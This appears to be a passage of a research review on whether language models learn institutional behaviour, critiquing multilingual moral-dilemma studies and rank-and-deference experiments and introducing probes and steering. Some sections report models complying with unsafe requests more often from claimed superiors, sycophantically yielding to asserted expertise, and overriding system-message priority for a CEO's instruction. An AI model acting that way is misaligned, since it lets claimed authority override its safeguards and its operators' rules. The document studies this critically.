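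Powdthavee did look at direction in Study 1. Ratings were somewhat stricter in languages whose speakers live under less corrupt institutions, but the correlation of −0.325 was far from significant (p = .394). In Study 2's ambiguous dilemmas, ratings of paying officials were more lenient in Hindi and Bengali than in Danish and Japanese, as the theory predicts. Ratings of employees who reported wrongdoing were also higher in Hindi and Bengali. A model that picks higher numbers in those two languages would produce both results. The near-zero correlation for the controls counts against that explanation, but only weakly, because ratings for the controls were lower and had less room to vary.

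### Thirty-six pairs are not thirty-six observations

To compare ambiguous with explicit dilemmas, Powdthavee did not use shuffling. He used Fisher's test for the difference between two correlations:

z = (atanh r₁ − atanh r₂) / √[1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)]

The paper compares correlations of 0.158 and −0.277, using n = 36 for each, and reports the result (z = 1.80, p = .036) as support for the hypothesis. But the 36 pairs come from only nine languages, so they aren't independent. With n = 9, z drops to 0.77 and p rises to about .22. When Chinese is excluded, the published z is 2.90 (p = .002), but it drops to 1.30 (p about .10) if n is 8 instead of 28. The amount of independent information is hard to determine, and the number of languages is only a rough substitute for it, but 36 is certainly too high. The formula also assumes two separate samples, but the same pairs appear in both. A better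 test would shuffle the languages in both conditions together and count how often the correlations differ by at least as much as the paper found.

The Bayes factors have the same problem, because Powdthavee's approximation also takes the number of pairs as the sample size. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With Chinese excluded, Powdthavee reports a Bayes factor of 29.6 in favour of a link with institutional distance. With eight languages as the sample size, the approximation gives about 2.5, which is weak evidence. The problem matters more because Powdthavee relied on Bayes factors instead of the correction for multiple tests that he had preregistered.

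The Mantel test is sounder, but it assumes that languages are interchangeable. They are not, because some, such as Hindi and Bengali, are related and spoken in neighbouring regions. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a map. Nearby places then have similar values on both variables, and shuffling destroys this similarity, so the shuffled data make a poor benchmark. When the smoothness was strong, the false-positive rate, which should have been 5 per cent, was 25 to 40 per cent with 50 places and up to 55 per cent with 200. These rates do not carry over directly to a comparison of only nine languages. The partial Mantel test, which is meant to control for geography or ancestry, was hardly better.

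Studies of countries have this problem too. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reanalysed twelve published correlations with controls for geographic and linguistic proximity. Half of the correlations were then compatible with no association. In their simulations, the controls that worked were those that modelled how similar each pair of nations is likely to be, and nine languages provide very little data for such a model.

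### Ambiguous dilemmas differ from controls in other ways

Powdthavee's clearest positive result is that ambiguous institutional dilemmas had more spread than the private controls. But their average spread was 0.18, no more than that of the controls in Study 1 (0.20). The reported effect size implies that the controls in Study 2 averaged about 0.1 or less. The difference is therefore due as much to unusually uniform controls as to any extra variation in the ambiguous dilemmas.

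Models rated the controls lower on average, and ratings near the bottom of a scale have less room to vary. Powdthavee responds to this concern by showing that explicit and ambiguous dilemmas had similar average ratings. This addresses the concern for the comparison between those two types of dilemma, which was not significant, but not for the comparison with controls, which was significant.

Translation may have added to the difference. GPT-4o produced most of the texts, and each control appeared in two renderings per language, one literal and one more natural. Averaging the two cancels some of the effects of wording. Each ambiguous dilemma had only a literal translation, so the effect of an odd phrase in Thai carried over fully into that dilemma's Thai average. Powdthavee chose a single rendering so that differences in style could not explain the results, and screened all the texts for fidelity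 and cultural authenticity. But literal translation has drawbacks too, and *MET* (2026) criticises multilingual moral benchmarks for failing to adapt culture-specific items. The question also differed, since models rated "the decision described" in ambiguous dilemmas but a named decision in the controls.

Most importantly, the study has no ambiguous dilemmas about private life, so it cannot rule out that uncertainty alone makes answers vary between languages, whatever the subject. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) put questions from international values surveys to GPT-4o-mini in the languages of the original questionnaires. The model's answers about political violence varied widely by country, although people nearly everywhere reject it. Vicario and colleagues suspect that the term "political violence" leaves too much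 room for interpretation. If so, a vague question can make a model's answers differ between languages even when speakers of those languages agree.

The same study found that the model condemned bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims almost uniformly, and more harshly than most populations do. This matches Powdthavee's null result for explicit dilemmas. But the study used a single small model, and its short survey questions gave no information about whether the surrounding institutions work.

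### Text, translation and distance from English

Countries with strong institutions tend to be rich, and their languages often have a lot of text online or are close to English, so a model may simply understand Danish better than Bengali. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that both the amount of training text and the distance between languages predicted how well Llama 2 and GPT-4 translated. These two factors are hard to separate. In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), which compares models with human brain activity, a language's share of the training data and its structural distance from the others correlated at 0.89 for models trained mainly on English.

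A model's answers could differ between languages because it understands some of them poorly, even if institutions have no effect. *Found in Translation* (2025) measured how closely models' answers in other languages matched their English ones. The small model Aya Expanse 8B scored 0.59 for languages in Latin script and 0.11 for those in Indic scripts, such as Hindi and Bengali. Newer models still have large gaps between languages. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy in judging values differed by 26 percentage points between its best and worst languages. Detailed marking criteria narrowed Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap from 16 points to 11. Clearer instructions can therefore make answers more consistent across languages, as Powdthavee also found with explicit dilemmas.

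Institutional quality and comprehension are not perfectly correlated. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026), Japanese was among the two worst languages for every model tested, although Japan has strong institutions. Vicario and colleagues also found that languages that produced similar moral answers did not group into known language families, so linguistic ancestry is unlikely to fully explain the differences between languages either.

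If models had absorbed the morality of each language community, their answers in Hindi should resemble those of Hindi speakers. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Model, Many Morals* with one of their benchmarks, which contains moral judgements collected separately from speakers of six languages. Across 13 open-weight models, agreement with those speakers, on a scale up to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On dilemmas that Chinese annotators had labelled, models did best in Russian. A separate check suggested that the translations had mostly kept the meaning. Some of these differences may arise because some sets of dilemmas are harder than others, but the low Hindi score makes it risky to treat models' Hindi answers as evidence of what Hindi speakers have learned about their institutions.

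Switzerland is a useful comparison because speakers of its four national languages live under one federal state. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested how models would vote in Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 per cent of votes, but a Mistral model did so on only half. The Mistral model answered yes 17 per cent of the time in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, though it refused 42 per cent of the Romansh questions. Most German text comes from Germany and Austria, so German and Romansh are not tied to identical institutional histories. Still, a gap that large is hard to attribute to institutions, and a model like this would add a lot of noise to any comparison between languages.

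### The Chinese exception

Powdthavee set Chinese aside because of two language pairs. Danish and Chinese are the furthest apart on his institutional measure, yet models gave nearly the same answers in both. Chinese and Hindi are close on that measure, but the models' answers in those two languages were among the most different.

Powdthavee offers two reasons. One comes from *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compared Chinese and American models with human answers to two surveys of morals and values. According to him, it found that even Chinese-made models questioned in Mandarin answer more like Westerners than like Chinese people, which would explain the match with Danish. But Vicario and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's answers on matters such as divorce and abortion moved towards Western values for many other countries too. Leaving out Chinese for this reason while keeping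 Hindi and Thai therefore needs an explanation.

His other reason is censorship. In the first study, DeepSeek, the only Chinese-made model of the six, judged institutional dilemmas in Mandarin more strictly than four Western models did, averaging 2.36 against their 2.84. It was more lenient than they were on Mandarin controls, at 2.12 against 1.79. In English, the institutional gap was only 0.23 points. Study 2 confirmed the extra strictness on institutional dilemmas in Mandarin but found no significant difference on the controls. A model that had absorbed the habits of people living with unreliable officials should be more lenient, so Powdthavee attributes the strictness to content moderation. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) gives this some support. It tested models on 145 political questions and found that Chinese ones refused far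 more often than others, though it cautions that the study cannot establish that regulation is the cause.

However, moderation in DeepSeek cannot explain much of the anomaly. In the Study 1 figures, the gap is 0.25 points larger in Mandarin than in English, but DeepSeek is only one of six models, so this moves the Chinese average by only about 0.04.

The amount of training text is a simpler explanation for the match between Danish and Chinese. Chinese is the only language in the set with both low institutional scores and an enormous amount of training text. If models give similar answers in the languages they handle well, Chinese should resemble Danish and English despite China's institutions. Removing Chinese also removes the best case for telling the two explanations apart, because strong institutions and plentiful training text are more closely correlated in the other eight languages.

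### Whether post-training hides the signal

Powdthavee concludes that models have institutional habits and that post-training suppresses them when a dilemma explicitly mentions the institution's failure. All six models had been post-trained, so he had no model without post-training for comparison.

Explicit dilemmas could also bring answers together simply because they replace a model's different assumptions about each country with the same stated fact. Suppose a model assigns a fair hearing a probability of 90 per cent in Denmark and 30 per cent in Bangladesh, and rates the bribe 2 when hearings are fair and 3, a more forgiving rating, when they are not. The ambiguous dilemma then gets 2.1 in Danish and 2.7 in Bengali. The explicit version states that hearings rarely help, so both ratings rise towards 3 and the difference disappears without any suppression. This cannot fully explain the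 results, because it predicts higher ratings for explicit dilemmas and Powdthavee found similar averages for both. That similarity is also a problem for his theory, since stating that the courts do not work apparently did little to make the ratings more forgiving.

Research on related questions has found mixed effects of post-training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which compared a Llama base model with later stages of its training, reports that post-training erases differences between cultures. In *Whose Norms?*, post-training made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow cultural norms and a Llama model less likely to.

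Powdthavee also had three LLM judges classify the style of the models' reasoning. The style varied more between languages in ambiguous dilemmas than in explicit ones. However, agreement among the judges was 0.49, below the minimum of 0.70 he had set, so he treats this finding as exploratory.

### A sharper use of the same variation

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) also compared languages in *State media control influences large language models*, but they predicted which way the answers would differ. They chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its language's speakers, and asked commercial models about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its own language favoured the government. The same team's Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports the same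 pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

This result is also a correlation, and media freedom may itself be correlated with the amount of available text. Waight and colleagues therefore changed the training text directly. They gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on news scripted by the Chinese government, followed by ordinary English post-training. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese news on the same topics had a weaker effect. State-controlled material can make up a large part of a model's training data in a small language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media at up to 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur.

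Institutions can therefore shape a model through the text they produce. But a ministry that praises itself in thousands of articles is sending the public a deliberate message, even if its influence on models has so far been unintentional, as Waight and colleagues believe. Powdthavee's hypothesis is about habits that ordinary people pick up from dealing with officials, which are a subtler thing for a model to learn from text.

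### What a replication should fix in advance

The number of languages matters more than the number of ratings. Another 40,000 ratings in the same nine languages would measure those languages more precisely but would not show whether the pattern holds in others. The plan should name every language and any exclusion, and commit to repeating the analysis with each language left out in turn, to show whether dropping Chinese changes the result more than dropping any other language. It also needs a rule for matching languages to countries, such as the 70 per cent threshold used by Waight and colleagues. Powdthavee gives Bengali the score of Bangladesh, although tens of millions of Bengali speakers live in India, and gives English the score of the United States.

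The dilemmas should cover all four combinations of subject and framing, including private dilemmas with uncertain outcomes. All of them should use the same question and the same number of translations. For each dilemma, the plan should state which languages are expected to produce more lenient answers. This is easy to predict for bribery, but the theory is much less clear about whether weak institutions should make people more or less approving of a street protest. Professional translators could prepare the texts, and a few factual questions about each story would show whether a model understood it equally well in every language.

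Before the ratings come in, researchers should have measures of training text, linguistic distance and national wealth ready, and should state how they will decide whether institutional distance predicts the answers better than these measures do. Some languages can help to separate these influences. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) included Portuguese, which is spoken in several countries, to see whether a model's values match those of one country, of all Portuguese speakers or of the United States. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varied the language of the prompt separately from a sentence such as "I am from India". If that sentence changes a model's answer whatever the language of the prompt, the model is responding to the country's name.

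The language in which a model reasons also needs to be held constant. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) had 13 models judge dilemmas written in English and Chinese while reasoning in either language. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation in judgements as the language of the dilemma.

Finally, native speakers should rate the same dilemmas. Powdthavee compared models with governance indices, which measure how institutions perform but not what people think of a driver who pays the officer. If Danes and Bangladeshis judge the driver alike but a model judges him differently in Danish and Bengali, the model did not learn that difference from them.

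## Assigning ranks and office roles and measuring behaviour

The most common test of institutional behaviour repeats an experiment that social scientists once ran on people, with models in the participants' roles, and measures the same outcome. The researcher can assign a model's rank in a single line of text. Because the researcher chooses the ranks, they cannot be confounded with national wealth or the amount of training text, as they could be in the comparison of languages. The test's weakness is that the line assigning the rank may also prompt the model to behave in a particular way.

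### A status experiment with film reviews

In 1972 the sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch published an experiment on enlisted Air Force personnel. Each participant judged whether a set of rectangles contained more black or more white, learned what an unseen partner had chosen, and then chose again. Both partners were enlisted, but the experimenters told them they differed in rank, so some believed their partner was an officer. This supposed difference in rank affected who gave way. Berger's explanation, known as expectation states theory, is that people treat visible rank as a sign of who will do better at a task, even when rank is irrelevant to it.

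Emilio Barkett adapted this experiment in his Columbia University master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, read the same film review and rated how positive it was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then received a description of its partner, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett counted any change of more than 0.01 towards the partner's rating as deference. Each condition had about 500 trials, and each trial used fresh copies of the model.

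When one copy was a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the junior deferred in 59 per cent of trials and the senior in 24 per cent. Copies of equal rank deferred about equally often. Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with an older and weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo:

| Pair | Ranks | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy of itself | Senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
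| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy of itself | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None given | 75.8% | 75.4% |

GPT-3.5-turbo deferred about three-quarters of the time whatever its rank. Barkett concludes that a real difference in capability outweighs rank, and that the models have some implicit sense of which of them is more capable.

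The figures do not fit this conclusion well. When ranks were equal, the stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one. It also deferred far more often to the weaker model (76 per cent) than to a copy of itself (43 per cent). The introductions in the thesis describe the partner's education and experience but leave out which model it is, and it is hard to judge a partner's ability from a single number between 0 and 1.

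Ties are a simpler explanation. A model can move towards its partner's rating only if their first ratings differ, and two copies of one model often give a review the same score. Suppose that copies tie in 45 per cent of trials, that different models never tie, and that a model moves 78 per cent of the time when the ratings differ. Copies would then move in 43 per cent of trials (0.55 × 0.78) and mixed pairs in 78 per cent. These rates are close to what Barkett found, and they could arise without either model representing which one is more capable. Berger's team avoided the problem by measuring how often people kept their first choice when their partner disagreed.

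The thesis's confidence intervals support this explanation. For copies of equal rank, the gap in deference was 1.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 3.0. If the copies had moved independently, roughly 500 trials would have given an interval about 12 points wide. The actual interval is 2.6 points wide, which implies that either both copies moved or neither did in about 98 per cent of trials. Whether they moved must have depended on something they shared, most likely whether their ratings differed.

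This objection doesn't explain the 35-point gap between senior and junior, because both faced the same disagreements. The gap probably arose more because the senior label reduced deference than because the junior label increased it. In the mixed pairs, the senior label cut GPT-4.1-nano's deference from 76 to 37 per cent, while the junior label left it at 77. The models seem to have nearly always changed their rating when they saw a different one, and the senior label made them more likely to keep their own. The final prompt encouraged changes by telling both models that considering a partner's judgement was "both legitimate and valuable".

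The junior copy deferred 15 points more often than a copy of equal rank, but ties could account for this too. Each model received its description before it rated anything, so an "expert" and a "trainee" may disagree more often in their first ratings than two copies with the same description.

*Belief in Authority* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations between agents. Agents in authoritative roles conformed less to the opinions of ordinary members of the public, and this explained the results better than extra deference by the public did. Formal positions such as judge, foreman or manager also had less effect than expertise or personal appeal. The gap between two rates of deference doesn't show whether an office has a junior who always yields or a senior who never listens, which are different problems.

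### When a rank is also an order

Barkett first ran a pilot study with milder prompts that described the partners' credentials and expertise, much as studies of people do. The gap in deference was only 6 points (p = .23). The later prompts assigned the roles of leader and trainee and stated whose "judgment takes precedence".

Telling the model that its partner's judgement deserves significant weight is an instruction as well as a social cue. Barkett acknowledges this and distinguishes it from the partner's doctorate and 18 years of experience, which are information about expertise. Post-training rewards models for following instructions, so much of the gap may come from obedience to the prompt, and a model with no knowledge of how offices work could produce it.

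Rank was also confounded with expertise. Unlike Berger's officers, the senior partner was supposedly an expert in the task, so deferring could have been a reasonable response to evidence.

It is hard to convey a person's authority to a model without also giving the model a reason to trust that person's answer. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) discusses an earlier study in which users' stated expertise changed how often models agreed with them by no more than 4.4 per cent. It attributes this weak result partly to phrases like "able to work independently on common tasks", which describe skill but not institutional standing. The users also described themselves, and a model may discount such claims because anybody can make them. The paper proposes attributing the opinion to a third person with a recognised role that suits the question, such as a board-certified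 physician for a medical question. This makes the authority more believable, but it also gives the model a better reason to agree, since physicians are usually right about medicine.

Newer models respond to authority too. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) tested how readily models abandoned their answers to economics questions when an objecting user was neutral, assertive or an expert in the field. Greater authority made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B more likely to yield overall. In GPT-5.4, it changed only how sharply the tendency to yield rose with the model's uncertainty. Listening to an expert mainly when unsure is roughly what a sensible person would do, and this report does not count it as deference.

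### Principals and teachers, bishops and priests

A study can also convey rank through people's jobs, without stating whose opinion counts. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi assigned six models to 14 pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, bishop and priest, and head chef and sous chef. Each speaker had a short character description, and the conversations ran for up to 15 turns. Three people who read pairs of these descriptions saw a difference in status 96.5 per cent of the time.

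The first measure was pronoun use. In human groups, leaders say "we" more and "I" less than other members. GPT-4.1 reproduced this pattern clearly. Words like "I" and "my" made up 1.66 per cent of what the superiors it played said and 2.32 per cent of what the subordinates said. Words like "we" and "our" made up 3.66 per cent for superiors and 2.94 per cent for subordinates. GPT-5 showed much the same pattern, and two Llama models showed a weaker one. Qwen 2.5 7B and Microsoft's Phi did not show it.

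This is fairly good evidence of unprompted behaviour, since choosing pronouns by rank is not an obvious way to obey a prompt. But the jobs differ in more than rank. A principal speaks on behalf of a school and might say "we" just as often to another principal. Vijjini and colleagues generated conversations between people in the same role for a different purpose, and these could show whether rank or the job itself explains the pronouns.

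They used those conversations to measure whether speakers adapt their style to each other. In the Wikipedia and Supreme Court data, the less powerful speakers adapted most. For each of eight classes of words, such as articles and prepositions, they measured how often people in each role use it among themselves. A speaker scores a point for each class in which their usage is closer to the norm for their partner's role than to the norm for their own, so scores run from 0 to 8. In Llama 3.1 70B, subordinates scored 7.1 and superiors 6.4. Subordinates scored slightly higher in the other models too, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The two GPT models scored about 4, the score expected by chance.

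It is strange for both speakers to score near 7. In the paper's illustration, pronouns make up 1 per cent of words when principals talk among themselves and 4 per cent when teachers do. To count as coordinating, the principal has to go above 2.5 per cent and the teacher below it. If both do, each ends up closer to the other's usual rate than to their own. Two speakers who scored 7.1 and 6.4 would both have to cross the midpoint in this way on at least five of the eight classes on average. This does not seem to be how people accommodate each other, and the measure may be picking up something else.

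Even a sound measure would need careful interpretation. Burton's *Science News* article *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* cites Mario Giulianelli, a computational linguist not involved in the study. He points out that echoing someone's words can help a lower-status speaker influence them, so a subordinate who echoes the boss may be trying to win the argument.

The other two measures concern influence. In the first, one speaker tries to change the other's mind on a topic such as health or finance. In the second, one speaker makes a request, taken from a standard set of unsafe prompts, that a model should refuse. GPT-5 judged whether each attempt succeeded.

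| Model | Persuaded by a subordinate | Persuaded by a superior | Complied with a subordinate's unsafe request | Complied with a superior's unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
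| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Superiors had more success in every row. The persuasion gap shrinks from 6.1 points in the small Llama model to 1.6 in the large one, which fits Vijjini and colleagues' suggestion that larger models may resist authority better. But the gap for unsafe requests is almost the same in both (2.0 and 2.1 points), and so is the difference in the use of "we". In the three models tested at several points in the conversation, the persuasion and compliance gaps shrank only slightly between the fifth turn and the fifteenth.

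Switching who does the persuading changes the rank of both the persuader and the target, so the design can't separate their effects. A model playing a teacher may yield to a principal because of the principal's rank, or a model playing a principal may resist persuasion from anyone, as Barkett's senior copies seem to have done. Conversations in which two principals or two teachers try to persuade each other would distinguish these explanations.

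Grading errors could also explain some of the reported effect. GPT-5 graded every conversation, including its own, and agreed with human graders in 80 per cent of the unsafe-request cases that people checked. The remaining disagreement is large compared with the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model complies with 5 per cent of unsafe requests whoever makes them, and that the judge catches every case. The judge also mistakes some refusals for compliance, 1 per cent of them when the model refuses a subordinate and 3 per cent when it refuses a superior, because refusals to superiors are more apologetic and sound half-willing. The reported compliance rates would then be 5.95 and 7.85 per cent. This gap of 1.9 points would come entirely from grading errors, and it is close to the 2.2 points reported for GPT-5.

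Nothing suggests that GPT-5 made this mistake, but an overall agreement rate cannot rule it out, because such a rate does not show whether the judge errs equally often in both conditions. The consistency across six models is also only weak evidence against the mistake, since the same judge graded all of them.

### The CEO and the intern

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models a writing task with two incompatible instructions, such as to answer in English and to answer in French, or to write more than ten sentences and fewer than five. A program can check which instruction the model followed, so the test needs no judge.

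They were mainly interested in the system message, where a developer sets rules that are supposed to take priority over the user's message. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message. In a second experiment, they put both in the user's message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern. They did not tell the model that a CEO outranks an intern or whose wishes should take priority, so this design largely avoids Barkett's confound. Two further versions compared an article in *Nature* with a personal blog, and the practice of 90 per cent of professionals with that of a single person.

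The measure leaves out replies that followed neither instruction. If R₁ is the share of replies that followed the higher-ranked instruction and R₂ the share that followed the other:

priority adherence = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

| Model | System message over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
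| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every model followed the social hierarchies more often than it prioritised the system message. Geng and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that models learned social hierarchies in pretraining, and that these hierarchies may influence their behaviour more than the roles developers add later.

But the comparison with the system message is misleading. Geng and colleagues gave each instruction to the CEO half the time and to the intern half the time, and also varied the order, so a model that ignored the titles would follow the CEO 50 per cent of the time. Qwen followed the CEO 54 per cent of the time, so the titles barely affected it. Claude followed the CEO 32 per cent of the time and the intern about twice as often. Only GPT-4o-mini clearly favoured the CEO.

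Qwen's rise from 14.4 to 54.0 per cent could be explained without the model giving more weight to a CEO's instruction. In the first experiment, the lower-ranked instruction had an advantage because it was next to the task in the user's message, while the higher-ranked one was in the system message. In the second, the two were side by side. Removing the advantage would bring a model that ignores rank up to about 50 per cent. The result for majorities is stronger, since all three models scored well above 50 per cent. But what most professionals do is also evidence of what is normal or sensible, so following it need not involve hierarchy.

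*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the CEO test for Qwen and two Llama models. Its figures are shares of all replies that followed the CEO, so they are not comparable with the table above. A share below 50 per cent does not mean that the model preferred the intern. The shares ranged from 34 to 61 per cent. The highest, 60.8 per cent, was for Llama 3.1 70B with more complex instructions. In that case the model must have favoured the CEO, because at most 39.2 per cent of its replies can have followed the intern. With simple instructions, the same model followed the CEO 42.5 per cent of the time. Qwen's figures for simple instructions are identical to those in an earlier version of *Control Illusion*, so they probably add no new evidence.

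A clean result would show that a model recognises who is entitled to decide, which is also part of how institutions work and something it could learn from memo chains. This differs from deference as this report defines it, since a model that writes in French because the CEO wants French has not changed its judgement. All the models in both papers date from 2024, and developers have since trained newer ones much more heavily on conflicts between instructions. It is not yet known whether a current model would follow the CEO, but a few hours of testing could answer this.

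### Unwritten rules in office email

Rank is the most visible part of office life and probably easier to learn than the unwritten rules. The classic account of those rules is *Moral Mazes* (1988), for which the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American companies. They told him that a manager must tell the boss what he wants to hear, even when he asks for dissent, and must never go over his head. They also described superiors taking credit for their subordinates' work and passing blame down to them. Staff handbooks don't contain these rules, and some state the opposite.

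An obvious test for such rules is to give people and models the same awkward work situation, have each write an email about it, and have a model judge which emails would succeed.

If models passed such a test twice as often as people, they might understand offices better, but the judge's preferences could also explain the result. The models that write and judge the emails go through similar training, in which people reward polite and considerate answers, so they may share an idea of a good email that office workers do not. The people might have written short, slightly brusque messages that work well between colleagues who know each other.

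A more capable judge might not solve the problem. If it preferred more tactful emails than a weaker judge did, it might better understand how people react, or it might just have learned to favour a certain style in post-training. Experienced managers could help decide between these explanations by grading the same emails without knowing who wrote them. Sending the emails to real recipients and recording what they do would be even better, but few employers would agree to it.

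Tact is also only a small part of what Jackall described. A tactful email can still break an organisation's most important rule if it goes to the boss's boss. Testing whether a model has learned this rule doesn't require a judge. In one version of the test, a manager has ignored a problem, and the quickest solution is to write to the director. The model drafts the email and fills in the recipients, and a program checks whether the director is among them. In a second version, the manager is on leave and has asked colleagues to contact the director, so writing to her breaks no rule. A model that has learned the rule should leave the director out of the first email and include her in the second.

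### A checklist for a cleaner test

These experiments have different faults, most of which are easy to fix. The following design reuses Anna, Ben and the 48,000-euro contract, but implies their ranks without stating them.

1. Convey rank through events. An earlier email in which Anna approves Ben's leave makes her his superior without a title. People should first read the thread and identify the senior person, and so should a fresh copy of the model. If the model cannot tell who is senior, the absence of a gap means little.

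2. Remove every sentence about whose view counts, then test such a sentence separately. This gives four versions: rank alone, the instruction alone, both, and neither. If "give more weight to Anna's figure" opens a gap of 30 points between colleagues of equal rank, while rank alone opens one of 5, obedience explains most of the combined result.

3. Separate rank from knowledge. Anna can be senior but new to the budget, or junior but the person who negotiated the contract. Berger's officers are a good model, because their rank was irrelevant to the task.

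4. Include a version without a colleague. Models sometimes change an answer simply because someone asks again. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) measures this by asking a model to reconsider its estimate without showing it anyone else's. It also presents the same number from a peer in neutral, confident, hesitant and wordy messages, which shows how much the wording matters. A superior's emails tend to be shorter and more confident than a subordinate's, so a test of rank should keep the wording constant.

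5. Script the disagreement. If the colleague's answer always differs from the model's by the same amount, ties cannot distort the comparison. Change one person's rank at a time and compare each result with a pair of equals, to show whether the junior gives way more or the senior gives way less.

6. Vary how sure the model can be. A figure in a spreadsheet leaves no room for honest doubt, but a sales forecast does. Deference on the spreadsheet is much harder to explain as a reasonable response to a colleague's experience.

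7. Where a model judge is unavoidable, hide the names and ranks from it, use judges from several developers, and exclude any model that took part. People should check a sample from each condition, and the study should report the judge's errors for each condition separately.

8. Run enough trials. Detecting a gap of 6 points, like the one in Barkett's pilot, takes about 1,100 trials per group for an 80 per cent chance of success if the rates are near 50 per cent. GPT-5's gap of 2.2 points on unsafe requests would take about 1,900. Both figures assume independent trials, so thousands of replies to the same few scenarios would not be enough.

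9. Make the scene unlike any published experiment. The models have almost certainly read about Berger's study, as Barkett points out, and Bose's conformity results show how much a familiar experiment's name can change a model's behaviour. A budget meeting is less recognisable than a pair of strangers who judge rectangles.

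## Looking for institutional structure in a model's activations

To find out whether a model encodes who outranks whom, researchers have to examine its activations. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, each token has a list of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers, so a 300-token memo produces about 39 million numbers. That is too many to read by eye, so researchers rely on a few tools that look for patterns across them.

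### Directions, probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Most of the tools assume that a model represents a property as a direction in this space, with activations lying further along it when the property is stronger. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis.

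The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. A researcher collects some texts with a senior speaker and others with a junior one, records the activation h at the last token of each, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = μ_senior − μ_junior

This is the difference of means. To score a new text, the researcher computes the dot product d · h by multiplying each number in d by the matching number in h and adding up the results. A high score suggests a senior speaker.

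A probe looks for the direction that separates the two groups best, which may not be the line between their averages. Suppose, with invented figures, that an activation has only two numbers and that seniority raises each of them by 2 on average. Among speakers of equal rank, the first number has a standard deviation of 1. The second has a standard deviation of 3, because it also depends on the topic. The difference of means gives both numbers equal weight, but the best probe gives the first nine times as much weight as the second. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the best linear probe is

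w = Σ⁻¹ d

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how activations vary within each group. Researchers often report a probe's AUC, the probability that a random senior text scores higher than a random junior one. Chance is 0.5. In this example, the difference of means reaches 0.81 and the probe 0.93.

Steering uses a direction to change the model's behaviour. While the model processes a text, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to its activations:

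h′ = h + αd

If the model's replies become more commanding as α rises, the direction can influence the model's behaviour. Adding any large enough vector will change the output somehow, so the experiment also needs a control that adds a random vector of the same length.

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, needs no labelled examples. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few components:

f = max(0, Eh + b)  and  ĥ = Df + c

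The list f contains each component's level of activity, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many components at once. A person or another model then reads the passages that activate a component most strongly and labels the component, for example "manager approves a request". The label is a guess, which the researcher can test by steering with the component.

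### A direction for the authority of a source

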